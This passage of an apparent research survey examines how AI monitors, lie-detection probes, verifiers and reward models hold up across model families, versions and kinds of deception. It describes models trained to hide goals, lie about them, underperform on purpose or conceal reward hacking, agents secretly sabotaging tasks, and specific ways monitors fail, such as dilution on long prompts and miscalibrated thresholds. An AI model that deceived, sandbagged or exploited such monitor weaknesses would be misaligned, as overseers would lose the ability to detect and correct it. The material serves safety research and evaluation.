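To check whether Gemma had an advantage in monitoring transcripts it had written itself, the researchers ran their main prompts on nine other models. With the action prompt, Gemma's AUROC on injections was 0.985, compared with 0.992 for Qwen3.6 27B, 0.982 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.976 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On decomposition attacks, several models did slightly better than Gemma. Evidently, Gemma didn't have much of an advantage on its own transcripts. But all ten monitors read the same transcripts, so this comparison can't rule out quirks in them that help every monitor, as Pramod and colleagues acknowledge.

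The researchers tested for one such quirk directly. Gemma had access to the harmful goal that the user was supposed to be hiding when it wrote the decomposition transcripts, so the transcripts might have revealed that goal. The researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without that information. The monitor that judges overall intent flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewrites, and its AUROC after the first eight messages fell only slightly, from 0.885 to 0.881.

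This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 34 of the monitor's 40 first flags in the rewrites were on the user's messages, which Gemma didn't write and which are identical in both versions.

In a second check, the researchers masked the user's stated intent in the same transcripts, and recall rose from 70% to 72%. Masking the agent's commentary as well raised it to 84%. If the monitor had relied on hints in the commentary, recall should have fallen. But the researchers set the threshold using unmasked harmless transcripts, so recall may have risen only because masking makes any transcript look more suspicious.

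Both checks used the prompt about overall intent. The action prompt gave the paper's most encouraging results and depends much more on what Gemma wrote, so testing it would have been more informative.

The researchers accepted a harmful injection transcript only if the agent named the target of the injected instruction or stated that it was following the instruction. They regenerated 426 transcripts that failed this requirement. The requirement makes the labels reliable, but it also means that the agent tends to announce what it is about to do. An agent from another model family might carry out the same instruction without comment, which could be harder for a monitor to catch.

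The researchers also found three patterns from earlier studies in their data, including the advantage of reading the whole conversation when looking for decomposition attacks. They point out that this doesn't make their new findings independent of the synthetic transcripts. A more direct check would be to have a second model write transcripts for the same tasks, with labels assigned by the same rules, much as Yan and colleagues did with Kimi and GLM.

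### New versions of the same model

A developer can greatly change a monitored model without changing its family. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Baker and colleagues (2025) that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal reward hacking.

Suppose a monitor reads only a model's reasoning and catches every shortcut mentioned there. If the model mentions 90% of the shortcuts it takes before retraining and 60% afterwards, the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 60%, even though the monitor and the model family are the same. Someone who counted only the monitor's alarms could conclude that the model had become better behaved.

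Retraining can also make a model easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues trained models to explain how added information, such as a suggested answer, affected their response. Monitoring scores generally rose across several models and monitors. The monitors had not changed, so the improvement came from the models' reasoning.

Comparing a monitor's results across versions is harder than it sounds, because the model's behaviour changes along with its reasoning. Suppose a monitor has to detect when a suggested answer influenced a model. The model might have given that answer anyway, and the monitor shouldn't get credit or blame for those cases. Let $p_1$ be the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer when it receives the suggestion, $p_0$ the rate when it doesn't, and $t$ the share of the suggested answers in the first condition that the monitor flags. Fu and colleagues prove that the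 monitor's recall $r$ on answers that the suggestion really caused lies between two bounds:

$$\max\left(0, \frac{t + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{t}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

$R$ is the smallest share of the suggested answers that the suggestion must have caused. The upper bound assumes that the monitor flagged as many of those answers as possible, and the lower bound assumes that it flagged the others instead.

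Here is an invented example with two versions of one model:

| | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | $R$ | Flagged, $t$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 20% | 0.75 | 60% | 47% | 80% |
| New version | 80% | 32% | 0.60 | 55% | 25% | 92% |

The monitor flags fewer answers from the new version, yet the upper bound rises by 12 points. OpenAI researchers had proposed this bound as a measure of how easily a monitor can read a model's reasoning, so a developer who tracked only the bound would report an improvement.

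The same disagreement occurs in practice. After one kind of retraining, Qwen3.5-4B's score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points on a set of logic problems, while its score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the data can't show whether the retrained model is easier to monitor.

Yan and colleagues tested the same monitor on a change of style and a change of family, so their work offers the closest comparison between the two. When they had a language model shorten the reasoning in their ordinary test without changing its answers or essential steps, OwlSight's average score fell from 69.6 to 65.5. Rewriting the reasoning in more neutral language with the same meaning lowered the average to 63.5. Most categories changed little, but the sycophancy score dropped from 74.7 to 34.0.

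A rewording lowered OwlSight's performance on sycophancy by about 41 points, whereas reasoning from Kimi and GLM had lowered it by at most 3. The rewording was artificial, and ordinary updates may have a much smaller effect. In Liu and colleagues' tests of AI-text detection, results varied little from one version of a model to the next. But studies by Baker and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues show that training can change how openly a model reports its own behaviour.

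A new version of a model could thus be as large a shift for a monitor as a new family, and it may need a different fix. Examples from more families may help a monitor that fails because a new family describes its shortcuts in unfamiliar words. But if a retrained model stops mentioning its shortcuts, more examples of reasoning won't help, and the monitor needs other evidence, such as the model's actions. A developer whose monitor has passed a test on Kimi and GLM would still have to test it on the next version of their own model.

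## What changes when the detector reads a model's internal activity?

A probe only fits the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers have to retrain it for each new model or translate between the old and new models' activations. Retrained probes have worked across many families when researchers told the models to lie. The same methods did much worse on lies that researchers had trained into models, even though those models all came from one family.

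### Why a probe doesn't fit another model

A linear probe has one weight for every number in a model's activations at a given layer and token. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models whose activations have between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers. A probe trained on a model with 2,048 numbers can't compute a score for a model with 8,192, because it has too few weights.

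A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when their activation vectors are the same length. Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3 Super both have vectors of 4,096 numbers, but training gave those numbers different meanings in each model. Suppose two toy models have only two numbers each. In the first, an honest answer produces (0, 1) and a lie produces (1, 1). In the second, an honest answer produces (1, 0) and a lie produces (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores the first model's honest answer 0 and its lie 1, but scores both of the second model's answers 1. The second model separates lies from honest answers just as clearly, but the difference is in the second number, which has a weight of zero in the probe.

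Developers can therefore hold out a model family in two ways. They can retrain the probe on the held-out family, using the training text, layer, design and settings they chose using other families. Or they can test an existing probe by mapping activations from its original model and the held-out model into a shared space and running the probe there.

A new version of the same model falls in between, because the old probe still fits and the axes may have moved only a little. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a strict test for this case, which keeps the probe's weights, scaling, layer and threshold from before the update. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), further training on coding tasks lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792.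 *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retrained probes recovered most of the performance that fixed ones lost after fine-tuning. The information was usually still present after the update, but in a different direction in the activations.

### One recipe on 31 models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran the first kind of test at the UK AI Security Institute. They tried four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters:

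- The *reasoning judge* is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's chain of thought and its answer, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.
- The *Apollo probe*, from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from activations on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe* asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no.
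- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation and uses the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.

The researchers retrained the last three for every model. For the test, they chose trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one again with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or 64 that encourage lying. They had tuned the detectors' settings on lies of the same general kind, but with different questions and prompts.

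Their main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector passes. A detector that catches 80% of lies and passes 98% of honest answers scores 0.89. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.50.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Results for individual models varied widely.

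| Monitored model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The Apollo probe's scores on Qwen models alone run from 0.64 to 0.95, which is also its range over the whole study, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how well the recipe will work on it. The best recipe also changes from model to model. The two probes are nearly level on Qwen3.5 27B, but the Apollo probe is 27 points ahead on Gemma 4 31B. A developer who tested only the Qwen model would have no reason to prefer the Apollo probe.

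The judge probably scored low on Llama 3.3 because the model doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. The judge also scored 0.60 or less on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which don't either. The Llama and Gemma 3 models are among the least capable in the study, so part of the judge's correlation with capability may just reflect whether the judge had any reasoning to read.

### Models trained to lie

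Cooney and colleagues also built 13 model organisms from two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One assumes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine *contente* when a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about being pleased with a trip, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Others invent citations on AI safety or deliberately fail maths questions in English.

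To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's replies to prompts that included them. GPT-5.5 made small corrections, and the researchers then trained the model on the corrected replies without the instructions.

An organism is a good test of a lie detector only if it believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex. In either case, a detector is right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such conflicting beliefs in seven existing sets of organisms. Many of those are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it claimed to have hidden behaviours that it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two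 Qwen models.

For their own organisms, the researchers discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the belief carried over to new tasks. The Qwen3.6 organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 78% of new cases where it was relevant.

The table compares median scores on the organisms with those for prompted lies by the same models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
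|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers retrained these detectors on each organism, so outdated weights can't explain the losses. Some of the losses came from the thresholds. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, but with a threshold based on ordinary instructions, its decisions were barely better than chance.

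The reasoning judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because of how the researchers selected the organisms. They chose ones that state their hidden belief in their reasoning, which the judge reads. This removed the cases the judge would be most likely to miss, in which a model lies without writing down what it believes.

The researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with the instructions about gender to separate the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so both failed on this kind of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained version, although the researchers checked only one of the hidden behaviours.

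### A threshold that was too low

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed.

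This can set the threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 500 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 0.8. The two short replies supply only 20 of the 49,020 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0.1. A probe with that threshold flags both short replies, which is 2% of the harmless replies instead of the intended 1%. It is also counted as detecting every lie that scores between 0.1 and 0.8. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, recall on one of the original datasets fell from 96% to 73.2%.

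### More training data and larger probes

Some of the losses on trained lies came from weak probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the text itself shows whether the last answer is false, for example when the assistant misreports what a tool returned. These true-or-false labels don't depend on the model being probed, so the same transcripts can train a probe for any model family.

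The largest of their four designs, the *axial probe*, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. On seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, it had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same data as the axial probe reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the larger design accounts for much of the gain. The comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe is approximate because the two studies used different questions and honest answers.

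The 0.94 also overstates how well the probe works, because the transcript still included the organism's reasoning, which states the hidden goal. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added an eighth organism, the median AUROC was 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. The researchers did almost as well with a much simpler method, which was to ask each organism whether it had responded truthfully and use the probability it assigned to admitting the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of the lies.

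The eighth organism provides the best evidence that a probe can detect more than suspicious wording. It promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so. It has no such goal with free-tier users, so the same denial is true. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones.

The probe did worst on the organism that fails maths questions on purpose, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation. They suggest that without the example, the model may not believe that it has the hidden goal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the model's reasoning, in which it often states that it was trained to underperform. The example also makes the test easier, because the transcript now contains evidence against the model's denial, as in most of the probe's training data.

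Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran something close to a held-out-family test of their recipe. They chose the training settings using the largest Qwen3.5 model, then reused them on four smaller Qwen3.5 models, three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3. In a full search on Kimi K3 and the largest Nemotron, the Qwen settings ranked first or second for seven of the eight combinations of model and probe design.

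The choice of design transferred less well. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary task, such as paying back friends after a trip, and in half the runs it also has instructions to secretly do something harmful. The table shows the share of steps that three of the designs flagged after the agent began its secret task, at a 1% false-positive rate. The covariance probe summarises how activations vary together across tokens.

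| Probe design | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 21.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Axial | 50.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Covariance | 73.0% | 29.1% | 64.5% |

The covariance probe was the best of the four designs on Qwen and the worst on Nemotron. The fourth design, a set of linear probes, scored highest on Nemotron, at 45.6%, and lowest on Kimi K3, at 16.4%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives.

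Within a family, every design had a far lower AUROC on the smallest model than on the larger ones. Rewording the question that the researchers appended to each step could change the AUROC by 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters.

### Moving the probe itself

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, moved probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B without retraining them. All three models first read the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors. The method then replaces each activation $h$ with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' activations $a_1, \dots, a_{48}$:

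$$c(h) = \left(\frac{h \cdot a_1}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert a_1 \rVert}, \dots, \frac{h \cdot a_{48}}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert a_{48} \rVert}\right)$$

This *relative code* has 48 numbers regardless of the size of the model's activations. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, all the angles would be the same, and a probe trained on one model's codes would work equally well on the other's. Real models are less alike than this, so the experiment measures how closely they match.

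Nyoma collected honest answers and role-played lies about 24 facts from each model, standardised the codes within each model and trained a linear probe on one model at a time. The probes' AUROCs on the other two families ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across the six pairings, with a mean of 0.933.

The lying prompts included role-play instructions, so they were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUROC between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but the results for pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so almost every honest answer scored higher than almost every lie. The padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's codes, so Nyoma couldn't tell whether the original result had depended on length or the padding had spoiled the test. Four of the six pairings involve Phi-3,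 so Qwen and SmolLM2 are the only pair of families with a controlled result.

Setting a threshold is also difficult in practice. Standardising the codes requires a sample of the new model's answers, and half the answers in Nyoma's sample were lies. In real traffic nearly all the answers would be honest, so the average code would differ and every score would shift.

Other work also suggests caution about shared spaces. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) aligned models using unlabelled text and found that closer alignment between two models didn't guarantee better probe transfer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) moved probes between models to predict which steps of a model's reasoning matter most. The probes were more accurate when both models came from the DeepSeek family than when the models came from different families. Families may represent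 importance differently, or the mapping between them may have lost some information.

### Longer prompts for the same model

A probe can also fail badly when the monitored model has not changed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or between large collections of code.

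| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging dilutes the evidence. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 5. With 99,900 tokens of code around it, the average is

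$$\frac{100 \times 5 - 99{,}900 \times 1}{100{,}000} \approx -0.99$$

The third probe in the table avoids this by processing ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest result, which would still be 5. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A test that held out a model family but used only short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

### Is the family or the behaviour the larger change?

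Rift allows a rough comparison between changing the model family and changing the type of lie, because Nyoma varied both in a single experiment. Some lies were role-play, and others were bluffs in a game the model was trying to win. The mean AUROC was 0.933 when only the family changed, 0.873 when only the type of lie changed and 0.821 when both did. The type of lie therefore mattered more than the family, although the uncertainty about prompt length applies here too.

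Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found large differences between types of deception within one model. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the tokens, the facts and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and 71.0% when they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, so the same factor mattered most in both families.

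The best instructions depended on the type of deception. With the standard pair of instructions, the probe on Gemma had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, though this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the pairs using the test results. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Shortcuts may have inflated those scores, but the scores suggest that Gemma's activations contained much more evidence than the general-purpose probes used.

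Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer an explanation based on experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The directions their probes weighted most heavily seemed to represent surface features of the training data. When they restricted the probes to a few directions that generalized, the probes did nearly as well on new kinds of deception as probes trained on those kinds.

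When developers retrain probes on each model, a new kind of deception has so far been a larger change than a new model family. It is less clear whether it also matters that the deception came from training. Two of Cooney and colleagues' three non-judge detectors failed on the gender lies even when the lies came from a prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the false answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions, which nobody had trained into the models for an experiment. Their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But they used only answers that another model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded at least 81% of each model's answers. Some models' truthful answers also came from very few questions.

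No study here fully varies both the model family and the kind of deception. Cooney and colleagues compared many families on prompted lies, but all the models trained to lie in their study are Qwen models. Training the same hidden behaviour into models from several families, then comparing it with a prompted version in each, would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, developers who retrain their probes for every model will learn more from holding out a kind of deception than from holding out a family. Developers who want to reuse an existing probe on a new model need to test both.

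## Do reward models and verifiers judge other families as well as their own?

Verifiers tend to judge other families' answers more accurately than their own family's. Most detectors in the earlier sections did worse on unfamiliar material, but a language model acting as a verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it or a related model wrote it. Testing a verifier only on other families can therefore make it look better than it is. The evidence on reward models is more mixed. In one experiment, reward models closely related to the model being trained produced better results than more accurate but less closely related ones.

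### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had language models check answers to nine benchmarks, which range from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. A *solver* answers a question, then a *verifier* reasons about the answer and labels it correct or incorrect. The study covers 37 models and compares how they check their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of other families. The verifiers are prompted, with no special training.

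A developer can use a verifier to improve a solver by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the share of final answers that are correct approaches the verifier's *precision*, which here means the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the difference between this precision and the solver's unaided accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - a, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

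Here $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ is its false acceptance rate. In this invented example, a verifier checks 1,000 answers from each of two solvers, and each solver is right 60% of the time.

| | Solver from another family | Solver from the verifier's family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
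| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Precision | 540/660 = 82% | 540/820 = 66% |
| Verifier gain | 22 points | 6 points |

The verifier accepts correct answers equally often in both columns, but its false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 70%, which removes nearly three quarters of the gain.

Accuracy alone can hide this problem. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has zero gain. Lu and colleagues tested their measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and found that it predicted the actual improvement well.

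### Leniency toward relatives

The main comparison uses the study's 21 post-trained models. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Their false acceptance rate on other families fell slightly. Verification produced the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked other families' answers.

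Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after training in reasoning and found that it widened this difference. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work, but they were better at checking answers from other families.

These trends alone don't prove that verifiers favour models from their own family. A strong solver makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where errors are harder to spot, and a strong model that checks its own answers is always checking a strong solver. The gain also can't exceed the solver's error rate, so it is at most 5 percentage points for a solver that is right 95% of the time.

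Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains may also be small because some models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appear in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may then add little.

In a separate analysis of 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues linked leniency more directly to resemblance. They used numerical summaries of the text to measure how similar each solver's solutions were to the verifier's own solutions to the same problems. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, among both the 24 same-family pairs and the 108 cross-family pairs. In the cross-family pairs, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Another measure, CAPA, instead compares which mistakes the models make.

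Half of the study's 108 cross-family pairs consist of two models with Qwen ancestry. The study counts its "DeepSeek" models as a separate family from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on output from its R1 model. If models accept wrong answers from their relatives more often, these pairs would raise the cross-family false acceptance rate, and the difference between related and unrelated models could be larger than the study found.

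In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) control better for the difficulty of the answers. They tested six models on questions about medical images and had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Their statistical analysis accounts for some verifiers accepting more answers in general and some models making more convincing mistakes.

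All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that would accept 50% of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

The most likely reason is that the verifier repeats the mistake. When Jin and colleagues asked models to solve the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the old ones. Models from one family share much of their training, so they may also share mistakes, but this study tested only whether models favour their own answers.

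The type of question matters for the same reason. A verifier can check a Sudoku grid row by row even if it could not have solved the puzzle, but to check a factual answer it usually has to know the fact. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic and mathematics than on questions that depend on recall.

If a developer builds a verifier on Qwen and tests it only on Llama and Gemma, the results may be a poor guide to how well it checks Qwen's answers. In the invented example above, the developer would expect a gain of 22 points and get 6. A developer who made the usual assumption that Qwen is the easy case, because the verifier is built on it, would skip the most important test, the one on Qwen's answers.

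### Reward models and the policy's lineage

In *reinforcement learning*, a reward model scores replies written by the model in training, called the *policy*. Each update makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the scores change the text that the reward model will have to score next.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *REWARDBENCH 2* that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good reply out of four. To test whether high scores lead to better training, they trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

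They also tested each reward model without training the policy. The policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the reward model chose one. The table gives the range of scores for each group of reward models. The last two columns come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 replies | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
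| Built on Tulu | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, prompts from another source | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among the policy's replies, but they barely improved the policy in training. The policy did not end up below its starting performance in the reported results, but the table gives each run's best checkpoint and could hide later declines.

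Some of the reward models differ only in the model they were built on, so they can be compared more closely. With the larger set of training data, the policy scored 60.4 when trained with the Tulu-based reward model, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones. With the smaller set, it scored 59.5 and 60.3 with Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with a Llama-based one. Scores were therefore 3 to 6 points lower with the Llama-based reward models, a loss of more than half the improvement that training could provide. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

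This result supports a narrower rule than "use the same family". Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so even the less related reward models are closely related to the policy. Malik and colleagues used no Qwen-based reward models in this experiment, because training is harder to set up when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers. The evidence also comes from only three Llama-based reward models and one policy.

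*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports consistent differences in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models and traces them to the base models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the source and amount of data held constant. These inherited preferences might explain some of the gap in Malik and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested this.

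### Why the two findings are compatible

If verifiers are too lenient toward related models, reward models may be too, which could make them worse for training those models. Malik and colleagues found a slight bias of this kind. They had reward models rank replies by eight models to 977 prompts, and the reward models tended to rank replies from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did.

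A uniform bias toward the policy's writing can do a lot of harm in a verifier but none in reinforcement learning. Suppose a scoring model adds 0.5 to every reply that resembles its own. If it is a verifier with a fixed threshold, more wrong answers will pass. In reinforcement learning, the update usually depends on how each of the policy's replies compares with their average score. If every reply gets the bonus, the average also rises by 0.5 and the comparison doesn't change. A bias toward particular bad replies does harm in both cases.

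Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which errors matter in training. In a simplified version of their model, the score that determines how often the policy produces reply $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the reply, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the average reward is 0.2 and a reward model mistakenly gives a bad reply 0.9. If the policy writes that reply 10% of the time, the upward push is $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. If it writes the reply once in 10,000 times, the push is only 0.00007. A test on fixed replies counts the two errors equally.

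Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors on sufficiently rare replies have little effect for a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer the replies have to be for the guarantee to hold. They also prove that some errors help, because an undeservedly low reward for a common, mediocre reply can keep the policy from settling on that reply before finding a better one.

So a reward model can score fixed replies well and still train a policy badly, if its few errors are on replies that the policy writes often or learns to write. This may have happened with the Llama-based reward models, although Malik and colleagues did not examine which replies caused the problem.

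Shang and colleagues also tested how well accuracy predicts training results, using 13 reward models to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. It usually rose when they excluded errors that training was unlikely to push the policy toward, but it remained weak.

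They found that giving less weight to replies the policy rarely writes didn't consistently improve the predictions, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. Errors on rare replies are probably not the main reason that accuracy predicts so poorly. The measure of improvement was another reward model's score, which adds some uncertainty.

### The most accurate judge may not be the best trainer

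Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in creative writing, using only models from the Qwen3 family. Their reward models are judges that read two stories and pick the better one, some after reasoning and others immediately. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes stories like the winner more likely. A larger Qwen3 judge, trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, supplies the reference verdicts throughout the study.

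On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the referee more often than the judges that answered immediately, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the immediate-answer judge reached the higher peak rating. The referee also answers immediately, so it may share those judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 judge compare the policies' stories, it preferred the policies trained by immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance.

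Another of their comparisons avoids the difference in format. They saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with the referee 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time, so selecting the most accurate version would have led to a worse policy. The result comes from a single series of judges, so it shows that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy, but not how often this happens.

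The policies also changed a lot during training. In one run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its rating peaked. The human-written stories used to measure the judge's accuracy are far less uniform, so the measured accuracy may no longer have held for the policy's stories. With a reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of about 460, and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. Averaged over the eight comparisons, ratings fell from peak to finish by 130 points with reasoning judges and by 60 with the others. On the standard rating scale, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of head-to-head comparisons.

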